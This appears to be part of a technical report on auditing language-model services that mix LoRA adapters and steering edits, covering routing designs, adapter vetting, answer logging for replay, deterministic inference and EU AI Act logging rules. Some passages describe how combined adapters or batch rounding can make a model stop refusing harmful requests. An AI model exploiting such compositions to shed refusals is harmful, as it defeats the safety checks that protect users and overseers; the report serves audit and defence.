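A layer computes much of its output by multiplying its input x by matrices of weights. One such matrix W in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W alone. It trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their combined effect to the output:

h′ = Wx + BAx

A reduces x to a few numbers, and B expands them to full width again. The count of numbers in the middle is the adapter's rank, r. At rank 6, A and B have only 49,152 numbers between them. (Most implementations also multiply BAx by a fixed scale.)

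Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write adapters and steering vectors in the same form. Both add something to an activation, but the adapter's addition BAx depends on the input, while a steering vector v is the same for every input. Suppose again that activations have two numbers. Let A be (0.5, 0), so that it halves the first number and ignores the second, and let B be (3, 1):

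| Input x | The adapter adds | The steering vector (3, 1) adds |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 2) | (6, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (−2, 2) | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) |

This adapter has rank 1, so it can push activations only along one line, but the size and even the sign of the push depend on the input. An adapter of rank r can push along any combination of r directions. An auditor needs only one comparison to find out whether a steering vector points against refusal, but for an adapter she has to compute BAx on real queries.

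An adapter sometimes differs little from a steering vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) cites work on models that had to apply facts learned in training but absent from the prompt. In that work, a single-layer adapter pushed activations in nearly the same direction for every token, and a steering vector could produce the same behaviour.

In general, though, neither method can do everything the other can. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that for small changes an edit in the right place can closely imitate a weight update. The match breaks down because a layer adds its update F(x) to its input x. Changing the layer's output weights alters F(x) alone, while an edit after the addition acts on the sum x + F(x) and can't easily separate the two. (The edits in this analysis are trained functions of the activation,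 which makes them more flexible than steering vectors.)

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, measured how much of an adapter's effect remains when it is converted into a steering vector. They computed how the activations at one layer start to change as the adapter's strength rises from zero, and averaged this over many prompts. They tested three habits (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) alone, in pairs and all together on three small models. Answers showed an intended habit 78.2% of the time with summed adapters, 42.6% with the vectors derived from those adapters, and 27.4% with ordinary mean-difference vectors. The vectors were at a disadvantage because they acted in only one layer, while the adapters acted in every layer. Even so, good results from mixing adapters are weak evidence that activation edits will mix as well.

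### One adapter per request

The first systems for serving many adapters at once applied a single adapter to each request, without mixing. *MoLoRA* (Shah and Wagle, 2026) describes two of them, Punica (2023) and S-LoRA (2024). All requests share one copy of the base model, and each request names its adapter. The software keeps most adapters in main memory, copies the requested one to the GPU, and makes room by removing the least recently used one. LoRAServe (2025) improves how adapters of different ranks share the hardware, but still assigns one adapter to each request.

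If a service applies only one adapter to each request, an auditor can treat it as a set of separate models. A thousand adapters need a thousand evaluations, and each evaluation applies directly to the live answers produced with that adapter. The remaining risk is that a request gets the wrong adapter, or the wrong version of the right one.

Shah and Wagle's design keeps the most used adapters in fixed slots on the GPU. In the background, the software updates a table of which adapter is in each slot. A log for such a system has to record the adapter and its version, because the slot number may later refer to something else.

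### Choosing a few adapters for each query

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *JevSoup*, mix exactly two adapters from a library of 14. A model called Jev reads the query and a written description of every adapter, and returns a probability for each. The system takes the two most probable, a and b, and changes each adapted weight matrix by

ΔW = ½ ΔWₐ + ½ ΔW_b (I − QQᵀ)

Here ΔWₐ and ΔW_b are the two adapters' weight changes, each of the form BA, and I is the identity matrix. The columns of Q span the input directions that adapter a responds to. The last factor removes those directions from adapter b's input, so b responds only to the part of the input that has no effect on a.

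Order matters, so there are 14 × 13 = 182 possible compositions. An auditor can test all of them because the weights are always one half and the same pair applies throughout the model. At 1,000 answers per composition, the number used earlier for each edit, this takes 182,000 answers.

LORAUTER, a system by Dhasade and colleagues, matches queries to tasks rather than directly to adapters. Its operator collects up to 200 solved examples of each task, tries the adapters on them, and records the best one. For a new query, the retriever finds the three tasks with the most similar examples and mixes their adapters, giving more weight to the closer tasks.

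This also limits what an auditor has to test. Dhasade and colleagues ran the system on 1,567 public adapters, which could form about 640 million sets of three. But the table has one adapter per task, so with 48 tasks at most 48 adapters can reach a user, and they can form at most 17,296 sets of three. An operator with thousands of activation edits could reduce testing in a similar way by admitting only the edit that works best for each kind of question.

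### A separate choice at every layer

*LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) selects adapters separately for each of 64 weight matrices in Llama 2 7B, two in each of the model's 32 layers.

To prepare an adapter a, the operator takes 20 examples from its training data and averages the activations μₐ that arrive at a given place. The adapter's prototype there is BₐAₐμₐ, the push that it gives to typical inputs of its own kind. When a query comes in, the system runs the unadapted model once, averages the activations h̄ over the query's tokens, and scores each adapter by cosine similarity:

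Sₐ = cos(BₐAₐh̄, BₐAₐμₐ)

An adapter scores high if it would push this query in the direction in which it pushes its own training examples. The system keeps the three highest scores and turns them into weights:

λₐ = exp(τSₐ) / (sum of exp(τS) over the three chosen adapters)

The number τ sets how strongly the best match dominates. For scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, τ = 1 gives weights of 37%, 33% and 30%, and τ = 10 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. The manifest should include τ along with the other settings of a composition rule.

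Three adapters out of 48 can form 17,296 sets. With an independent choice at each of 64 places, there are

17,296⁶⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷¹

possible combinations, before counting the weights. As with activation edits, most of them are probably unreachable. Using one set everywhere would bring the number back to 17,296, but when D Souza and colleagues tried this, it gave the lowest scores of all the variants in that experiment.

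Separate choices also weaken the evidence from testing adapters one at a time. The weights at each place add up to 1, so the mixture there, like any average, can't push further in any direction than the strongest of the three adapters does on the same input. But a test of a whole adapter runs it in all 64 places. The live system may use it in only ten, with other adapters before and after, and no test of single adapters covers that arrangement.

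On the 48 tasks, this scoring rule averaged 50.2 with Llama 2 7B, while comparing queries and examples in the unadapted model averaged 44.5. The rule would not work for steering vectors. A steering vector adds the same amount to every input, so it would always change the query and the examples identically, and every vector would score 1.

*qa-FLoRA* (Shukla, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) uses every adapter it is given. At each layer, it measures how far each adapter shifts the model's next-token probabilities from those of the unadapted model, and weights the adapters in proportion to that shift. This requires no examples or training, but it gives a harmful shift as much weight as a useful one of the same size.

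### Per-token choices and generated adapters

Shah and Wagle's MoLoRA chooses adapters for each token because one request can need several skills. Writing code that solves an equation, for example, takes both programming and mathematics. A small trained network scores the adapters from the token's activations, and MoLoRA uses the highest-scoring one or a mix of the top few.

With four adapters trained for different kinds of reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen3-8B, a model 4.7 times larger, by 14% on school arithmetic and by 2.1% on graduate-level science questions. Some of the gain presumably comes from the adapters' extra training rather than the routing. An auditor could test four adapters in a day, but even with only one adapter per token, a 100-token answer allows 4¹⁰⁰ adapter sequences. The choice of adapter also depends on the words the model has already produced, so two runs of the same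 query can use different sequences.

*MoEGen* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores a library of eight short codes, each 32 numbers long, instead of finished adapters. For every query and every adapted matrix, a router picks two codes, and a small network turns them into a new matrix A. The matrix B is trained once and stays the same for all queries.

Because B is fixed, BAx is always a mixture of B's columns, whatever A the network generates. The main experiments use 64 columns. Some of the adapted matrices write directly into the residual stream. For those matrices, an auditor can compute in advance how much of the refusal direction the columns can reproduce, and so how strongly any generated adapter could push against that direction for an edit of a given length. Later layers could still turn a push in a different direction into a loss of refusals. HyperSteer does not allow this calculation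 because it generates whole steering vectors.

| Design | What it stores | What it chooses | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevSoup | 14 adapters | An ordered pair for each query | 182 |
| LORAUTER | One adapter for each of 48 tasks | Three for each query | At most 17,296 |
| MoLoRA | 4 adapters | One for each of 100 tokens | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| MoEGen | 8 codes | Two at each of 128 matrices | 1.7 × 10¹⁸⁵ |
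| LoRAWeaver | 48 adapters | Three at each of 64 matrices | 1.7 × 10²⁷¹ |

The number of stored parts is a poor guide to the number of compositions, which depends most on how often the system chooses. MoEGen has the second-smallest library in the table but the second-largest number of choices.

### What mixing does to quality

Mixing adapters helps most when none fits the query exactly. Dhasade and colleagues removed the adapter for each test task and measured how well the others could replace it. With Llama 2 7B, the best single remaining adapter reached 81.8% of the removed adapter's performance, and a mixture of three reached 88.4%. When the 1,567 public adapters replaced the curated ones, the mixture still reached 85.7%.

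Results are less consistent when the right adapter is available. On almost the same benchmark, LORAUTER scored 101.2% of the right adapter's score when used alone, whereas LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2 against the right adapter's 58.2. The two papers average their scores differently, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. LORAUTER's labelled examples probably help it put more weight on the right adapter. On one kind of reading question, mixing lowered the score by 24 points, from 71.0 with the right adapter alone to 47.0 with LoRAWeaver.

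Shukla and colleagues tested questions that need two adapters at once, such as mathematics in Russian. On Llama 3 8B, mixing the adapters with fixed equal weights scored 38.5 on average across mathematics, programming and medicine, while qa-FLoRA, which sets the weights for each query, scored 44.2. A router trained on examples of such combined tasks scored only slightly higher, at 46.1. In programming with Llama 2 7B, qa-FLoRA did no better than equal weights.

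The JevSoup experiments suggest that average accuracy is a poor test of retrieval. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 14 multiple-choice tasks:

| Adapters used | Average accuracy over tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 64.05% |
| Two at random | 72.43% |
| Jev's first choice alone | 73.24% |
| Jev's first two, simply averaged | 74.64% |
| Jev's first two, with overlap removed | 75.30% |

Two adapters picked at random gave about three quarters of the full improvement. The adapters may all teach something general, such as how to handle multiple-choice questions. A broken router would have lowered the score by less than three points, which an operator could easily miss on a dashboard. An auditor of activation edits therefore needs to run the test with labelled queries even when the answers look good.

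Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured interference directly by permanently adding four public adapters (for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine) to Llama 3.1 8B, without routing. When they simply summed the adapters, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 62.8% to 44.5%.

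On the arithmetic problems, the loss from adding the adapters together at full strength looks like the sum of their separate effects. Alone, the programming, mathematics and general adapters lowered accuracy by about 2.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points, and the medical one raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, very close to the 10.5 the researchers measured. For this model and this skill, testing each adapter alone would have predicted the combined damage quite well.

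They would not have predicted the effect of reducing the adapters' strength. When Aharon and colleagues halved every adapter before summing, they recovered nearly all the loss on the arithmetic problems rather than just half, reaching 70.5% accuracy, and about two thirds of the loss on the programming problems.

### An audit of public adapters

Aharon and colleagues settled on these four adapters after rejecting two others. They checked that the base model named in each adapter's configuration file was exactly the model under test, and that the adapter changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. They measured the change as the square root of the sum of squared entries in the scaled product BA, taken over all adapted matrices, and required it to be greater than 1.

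One public adapter, listed as a programming specialist, scored 0.02 and did practically nothing. Another scored about 46, far more than any accepted adapter. Its page presented it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. These are the results on GSM8K when the researchers summed different sets of adapters:

| Adapters summed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| The four accepted ones | 61.5% |
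| The four, plus the near-empty one | 61.2% |
| The four, plus the one for the wrong base | 38.1% |
| Two accepted ones and both rejected ones | 49.1% |

The second row repeats the earlier experiment with newer test software, which accounts for the difference of about one point. The last row shows the first set the researchers assembled. In that set, merging appeared to lower the score by 21.7 points, but the real figure for sound adapters was 9.2. Defective adapters had inflated the apparent interference by 12.4 points, or roughly 10 by the paper's more cautious summary. The adapter for the wrong base model caused almost all of that inflation.

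Such mismatches are easy to find. The researchers searched a public site for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and checked 40 random results for each model. Only 6 of the 80 passed. Of the 62 that would load, 41 listed a different base model and 11 were nearly empty. Many of the mismatched adapters probably work well on the base they were made for, so the figures measure how often a careless download would go wrong, not how many adapters are bad.

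A quick behavioural test would not have caught the worst adapter, which was made for the wrong base model. The mismatch was visible only in the configuration file. On ten short prompts, this adapter shifted the next-token probabilities by 0.10 on a standard measure, compared with 0.42 for the sound mathematics adapter. The mismatched adapter left the most likely next token unchanged on 80% of the prompts, and the text was fluent.

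These numbers also show a weakness in qa-FLoRA's rule. The three sound adapters (programming, general and medical) had shifts of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.06. If a system combined them with the misfit and the same values held at some layer, the misfit would get 0.10 / 0.21, or 48%, of the weight there.

Both checks matter more for activation edits. A steering vector is a list of numbers, and one made for Llama 3 8B can be applied to Llama 3.1 8B without an error, because both models use activations of 4,096 numbers. Unless the library stores each vector's base model, layer and token positions, nobody can check them later.

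A nearly empty vector can also do more harm than a nearly empty adapter. If two sets of example texts barely differ in their activations, the vector computed from their difference is mostly noise. Many libraries, including RISER's, then scale each vector to length 1, which turns that noise into a full-size edit. The auditor should therefore check each vector's original length.

### Missing safety tests

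The six mixing designs are compared on accuracy, overlap with reference texts, or speed. None of their main experiments measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests when it uses several adapters. D Souza and colleagues warn that a wrong selection can amplify an adapter's biases, and Dhasade and colleagues recommend vetting adapters and adding safety filters, but both leave this work to the operator. Aharon and colleagues state that an adapter can pass their checks and still be harmful.

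This is a serious gap, because a model can lose its refusals and still have good accuracy. Research from March 2026 reports that adapters that each pass a safety check alone can make a model stop refusing when combined. Mixtures of adapters therefore need their own safety tests, as do combinations of activation edits.

### Lessons for activation edits

The practice most worth copying is identifying every part exactly, as the manifest does. Aharon and colleagues publish a checksum for each adapter file and for the base model. The JevSoup paper gives the version of its router, jev-1.13.0, and the random seed that fixed the order in which the router read the descriptions. An operator who relies on another company's router needs its version number, because an update could change which edits are selected even if every file in the library stays the same.

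Aharon and colleagues also tested each adapter alone before testing the mixture, which made the loss from summing adapters much easier to interpret. Routing records are equally valuable. D Souza and colleagues plotted the top adapter at each layer for a set of science questions. The adapter trained on those questions ranked first in many layers but not all, and the mixture scored 70%, compared with 66% for that adapter alone. An auditor can make such comparisons only if the system records its routing choices.

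The comparison with adapters is weakest on library size. MoLoRA's four adapters form 6 pairs, JevSoup's 14 form 91, and LoRAWeaver's 48 form 1,128. An auditor can test every pair in each of these libraries, but a thousand activation edits form 499,500 pairs. The difference is partly due to the storage and computation each item needs. One of LoRAWeaver's adapters takes up about 6.3 megabytes and requires training. A steering vector for the same model takes up about 8 kilobytes and needs only a few runs of the model, so an operator has little reason to limit the number of vectors.

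Adapters also usually come from a deliberate project, in which someone chose a task, assembled training data and held back some examples. The auditor can use those examples to test whether the adapter performs that task. But Jumle's memory and Neural Procedural Memory write their edits automatically. Nobody reviews these edits before they take effect, and there may be no held-back examples for testing them. The auditor of such a library has to examine the process that writes the edits, by feeding it varied material and testing a random sample of the resulting edits.

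## Logging an answer so that it can be replayed

Suppose a woman reports that the health assistant told her ibuprofen was fine for her mother, who takes warfarin. An auditor can read the answer, but finding its cause requires knowing which four edits the model received and rerunning the query with and without them. The auditor can do both only if the operator kept the right record when the model answered.

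### The fields of a record

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, a paper on making models' answers repeatable, write down everything that an answer y depends on:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and weights, and D the deployment, meaning the serving program and the GPUs it runs on. T is a set of low-level settings that the operator fixes in advance. B is the state of the batch, the group of requests that the GPUs process together. A system that edits activations also depends on the composition. A record for the warfarin question would therefore need these fields:

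| Field | What it holds | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Query and context | All text the model received, with system prompt and earlier turns | The retriever and the model both depend on it |
| Manifest version | One checksum | Identifies the vectors, keys, models and rules in force |
| Retrieved edits | Four edit numbers, similarities (0.82, 0.79, 0.74, 0.71) and weights | Lets the auditor rebuild the edit without the retriever |
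| Best rejected edit | Its number and similarity (0.70) | Gives the margin |
| Gate decision | Score, threshold and result, if there is a gate | Distinguishes a closed gate from a failed retrieval |
| Strength, layers, positions | The values that the software actually applied | A cap or a bug can override the manifest |
| Seed and sampling settings | Seed, temperature, length limit | Fixes the random choice of words |
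| Software and hardware | Version of the serving program, type and number of GPUs | Different set-ups round numbers differently |
| Batch conditions | Requests and tokens in the batch, text reused from the cache | These also affect rounding |
| Answer | Every token, with the time | Gives the replay something to match |

Logging the composition is useful even though an auditor could recompute it from the manifest and the query, because the auditor can then compare the two versions. If they differ, something went wrong before the model began its answer.

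The software field matters because two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token. In reinforcement learning, one program often writes the text and a second recomputes the probability of each token. Xin and colleagues found that, with ordinary settings, the two agreed exactly on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. An auditor who replays answers with her own script instead of the operator's serving program should expect similar mismatches.

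### Storing the edit or its identifiers

The most direct way to record an edit is to store the edit vector itself. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes about 8 KB. Storing one for each of ten million answers a day takes about 80 GB a day, or about 30 TB a year.

Logging identifiers takes far less space. The edit numbers, similarities, weights and settings for each answer fit into about 200 bytes, so the same ten million answers take 2 GB a day. The operator also has to keep every old version of the library, but 1,000 vectors take only 8 MB, so a new version every day for a year adds 3 GB.

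Replay works only if the old versions stay unchanged. If an engineer improves edit 87 and saves the new vector under the same number, every earlier record that lists edit 87 will point to a vector that the model never received, and nobody reading the record could tell. The operator can prevent this by naming each edit after a checksum of its contents. The operator also has to keep the old base model and embedding model, and a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If the embedding model belongs to another company, the old version may become unavailable, and the logged edit numbers would then be the only evidence of what the retriever chose.

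A sensible compromise is to log identifiers and a 32-byte checksum of the finished edit for every answer. The checksums add 320 MB a day, and they let the auditor rebuild an edit from its parts and confirm that it matches the original bit for bit. The operator could also store the complete vector for one answer in a thousand, which would add about 82 MB a day, in case the rebuilding process has a bug.

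Some designs have no identifiers to log, and others require logging more than identifiers. For HyperSteer, the operator has to store either the generated vector or the exact version of the network that generated it, along with both of the network's inputs. For Neural Procedural Memory, the record must include the eight retrieved tasks, the kind of contrast and the chosen strength.

### Edits that change during an answer

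The health assistant composes one edit per answer and applies it in one layer, whereas DSEM retrieves again every four tokens and edits every layer. In a model with 32 layers, each DSEM edit takes 32 × 8 KB = 262 KB. A forty-token answer involves ten edits, or 2.6 MB. Storing the edits for ten million such answers a day would take 26 TB daily, or ten times that if the answers were 400 tokens long. If the system instead logged nine identifier-distance pairs per retrieval, at 8 bytes each, a forty-token answer would need 720 bytes.

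IDEEA chooses an arrow at every edited head for every token. With four arrows to choose from at each of 64 heads, each choice takes 2 bits, so logging the choices takes 16 bytes per token. Logging the arrows themselves would take 16 KB per token in Mistral 7B, where each head works with 128 numbers.

Apart from size, replay is difficult because in DSEM the words already written determine the next retrieval, so one different word can change every later edit. The auditor can instead apply the logged edits at their logged positions, but after the first different word, the model is writing text other than the text those edits were retrieved for.

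### Why the same record can give another answer

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on which kernel (a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices) it runs. The serving program picks fast kernels for the current batch, partly by the number of tokens in it. The same request may therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is and whether the request's opening text is already in the cache. Xin and colleagues explain that the GPU groups the additions differently when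 a model processes 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it processes all 150 at once.

The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidates for the next word are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school arithmetic problems at three levels of load, always taking the most probable token so that nothing was chosen at random. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. In Llama 3.1 70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an operator watching only the average would not have noticed these changes.

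### Near ties and rebuilt indexes

Rounding differences can also change which edits are retrieved. Suppose the retriever returns the four edits most similar to the question, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.83121 and the fifth 0.83120. On replay, the embedding model processes the question in a different batch, and the scores come out as 0.83120 and 0.83121. The retriever now returns the other edit, so one of the four edits in the composition is different.

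Coarse number formats turn such near ties into exact ones. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both scores become 0.83203 and the tie-breaking rule decides between them. Computing the similarities in 32 bits separates the scores again, but can't remove rounding differences already present in the query's vector.

How often this happens depends on the margins, which the operator can read from the log. If 1% of queries have a margin below 0.001, spread evenly over that range, then 0.01% have a margin below 0.00001. At a million queries a day, that is 100 queries a day. If the system retrieves ten times per answer, a margin that small can occur at any of the ten retrievals.

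*MarginGate* (2026), which deals with choosing words rather than edits, checks a token against a repeatable calculation only when the leading candidates are nearly tied. The retriever could do the same by recomputing the query's vector alone, with fixed kernels, whenever the margin is below 0.0001. This limit is well above the rounding error, so a query whose margin is just above or just below it gets the same edits. Rounding all similarities to three decimals before comparing them doesn't solve the problem, because scores close to 0.8315 can then fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

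Approximate search can cause larger differences. With millions of keys, operators often build an index instead of comparing the query with every key. The index might be a network of links between similar keys, which the search follows toward the query. This is fast but sometimes misses a true neighbour. Many methods of building an index involve random choices or depend on the order in which keys arrive, so two indexes built from identical keys can miss different neighbours. If each build independently misses 1% of true neighbours, the search returns all four nearest edits for 0.99⁴ = 96% of queries, and two builds disagree on nearly 8%. In practice, both builds probably miss neighbours on the same hard queries, which would lower the rate of disagreement.

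The operator should therefore save the index file as well as the recipe for building it. If the library is small, she can skip the index and compare the query with every key. Comparing a query with 1,000 keys of 1,000 numbers each takes a million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs several billion for one token.

### Refusals under different batch conditions

An auditor of a medical assistant will care more about whether rounding can turn a refusal into compliance than about changes in wording. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions and comparing the labels that an automated scorer gave the answers. The prompts included harmful requests and, as a control, exam questions. In the first study, which covered 31,410 scored answers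 from three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. On a smaller set with a higher share of sensitive prompts, the figures were 1.68% and 0.42%.

The follow-up work doesn't support the impression from those numbers that batching mainly disturbs safety behaviour. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes by hand, only 17 were real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it depends on one person's judgement. In an extension to 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the original imbalance disappeared. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and changes toward refusing outnumbered changes toward complying by 159 to 81.

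In the extension, models whose text changed more often under batching also tended to have more changed safety labels, with a correlation of 0.909. An auditor can count changed texts without a grader, so the count is an easy way to screen for models that need a closer look.

Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. He found no overall effect, but the experiment could only have detected one of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and he could confirm from the logs that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 labels that did change, 28 moved toward unsafe answers, an imbalance too large to dismiss even though 31 changes are too few to act on.

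The clearest result comes from a vLLM rerun of 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. Under different batch conditions, 25 prompts produced different text and 22 produced different labels. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, no text or label changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused the changes in this program, on one type of GPU and with three small models.

At a rate of 0.16%, a set of 3,000 harmful test requests would contain about five whose outcome depends on the batch. None of these models used activation edits. In a system that retrieves edits, rounding can change which edit is chosen as well as the answer, so the rate may be higher. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch settings that users will get, and this advice applies at least as much to systems that retrieve edits.

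### What repeatable answers cost

Inference is batch-invariant when a request produces the same output, bit for bit, no matter which other requests are in its batch. vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, achieve this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. The highest figures are partly due to servers receiving requests faster than they could answer them. In two comparisons at loads each server could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

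Other papers also report that the usual method slows servers down. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server produces by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven requests had to be repeatable, but throughput fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slow kernels. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why people have mostly used deterministic inference for debugging.

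Researchers have since found ways to pay less:

| Method | How it works | Cost or saving |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Writes tokens at full speed, rechecks them in a fixed order and redoes mismatches | Applies only to the requests that the operator selects |
| MarginGate | Does the same, but only for near ties | Rechecks fewer tokens |
| CoRun | Pads every batch to a standard shape, so that the fast kernels add in the same order | Avoids most of the slow kernels |
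| Detent | Keeps fast kernels and fixes the few values by which the program chooses between them | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |

Selecting requests sounds ideal for an auditor who wants to replay only a sample. But in tests by Xin and colleagues, LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent even when just 2% of requests had to be repeatable, and Detent made all of them repeatable. (They tested their own version of LLM-42, which ran within 1.1% of the official one in the same kind of test.)

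Since November 2026, an operator can no longer object that exact replay would halve the speed of the service. Answers still match only on the same deployment with the same fixed settings. Retuning Detent for new traffic may change the wording of answers, so the record needs to include the settings in force. An outside auditor who wants to replay a 70-billion-parameter model served on four H100 GPUs needs the same hardware setup. The method also fails with some 8-bit number formats, which share a scaling factor across the batch.

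Replaying randomly sampled answers requires separate safeguards. Under Detent with fixed seeds, all 512 sampled answers replayed exactly on each of three models. In SGLang's deterministic mode, one user's sampling settings could prevent another user's answer from replaying exactly. Seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

These methods don't cover the retriever, so the operator also has to run the embedding model repeatably and add the four retrieved vectors in a fixed order, such as by edit number. Adding the finished edit to the activations needs no extra precautions, because the software does it separately for each token.

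### A replay test

The auditor can find out how good the records are by drawing 1,000 logged answers at random and replaying them through the live software at another time of day, when the batches differ. In a free replay, the retriever chooses the edits again. In a forced replay, the software applies the logged composition. She then checks three things: whether the model received the same edit, whether it wrote the same text, and whether a grader who doesn't know which answer is the original gives the same judgement. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

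| Replay | Same edit | Same text | Same judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, normal mode | 993 | 520 | 984 |
| Forced, normal mode | 1,000 | 523 | 988 |
| Free, batch-invariant mode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 480 changed texts in the first row are not a concern. The seven changed edits matter more, and the logged margins help to explain them. If five of the seven queries had margins below 0.00001, rounding is the likely cause. If the other two had margins of 0.02, they would be the test's most important finding, because they would mean that something the manifest doesn't cover has changed, perhaps a rebuilt index or an updated embedding service.

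The 16 changed judgements may come from inconsistent grading. To check, the auditor can have the original answers graded twice. If nine verdicts change between the two gradings, inconsistency could explain most of the 16. She should still read all 16, because Kadadekar's scorer was wrong about nearly three quarters of the changes it reported.

The last row is possible only if the assistant was already in batch-invariant mode when it first answered. Switching the mode on later makes the replays identical to one another but can't recreate the rounding in the original batch. With 1,000 exact matches, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of records would fail to replay.

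An auditor can also use the record to investigate a single complaint. Suppose the four edits behind the dangerous ibuprofen answer included "Reassure a worried relative". The auditor forces the logged composition and runs the question 200 times with different seeds. The model approves of ibuprofen 24 times, compared with twice when she removes all the edits. When she removes only the reassuring edit, and keeps the others at a quarter each so that their strength stays the same, it approves three times. She can conclude that the reassuring edit is very probably the main cause without reproducing the exact answer. She could not have shown this from the answer's text alone.

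### What EU law and the logging standard require

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires "high-risk" systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, to monitor the system after its release, and to follow how it operates in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition at a distance: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

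Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both rules apply unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

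None of this applies yet. Amendments from July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, set the start dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A health assistant is not automatically high-risk, but one that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment would probably fall under the later date.

Article 12 doesn't mention compositions, edits or anything else inside a model. It arguably covers them indirectly, because an operator who doesn't know which edit produced a dangerous answer can hardly identify the situations that create a risk. An operator could defend logging only the query, the answer and the manifest if the replay test shows that anyone can recompute the composition from them. That defense fails where rounding or a rebuilt index can change the selection. The law can reasonably be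 read as requiring enough information to recover the composition, but it has no explicit rule to that effect.

Even broad readings of Article 12 of the EU AI Act have focused on matters other than replay. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient because they don't show who delegated what to whom or whether anyone exercised oversight.

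The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office order operators of the systems it supervises to retain all data needed to check compliance. Such an order could presumably cover old versions of an edit library.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, should provide more detail. The 2025 draft on iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) page lists events that should trigger an entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks and model drift. It has separate clauses for required and recommended information. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. With an edit library, for example, developers probably wouldn't think to log the best rejected edit until they had seen a near tie.

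Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached its final-draft stage that spring and that a related European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The German standards body DIN lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one published in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Whether operators have to log compositions may therefore depend on what information the finished logging standards require. Until they are finished, an auditor who needs the composition should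 ask for it in her contract with the operator.

### Deleting what a user wrote into an edit

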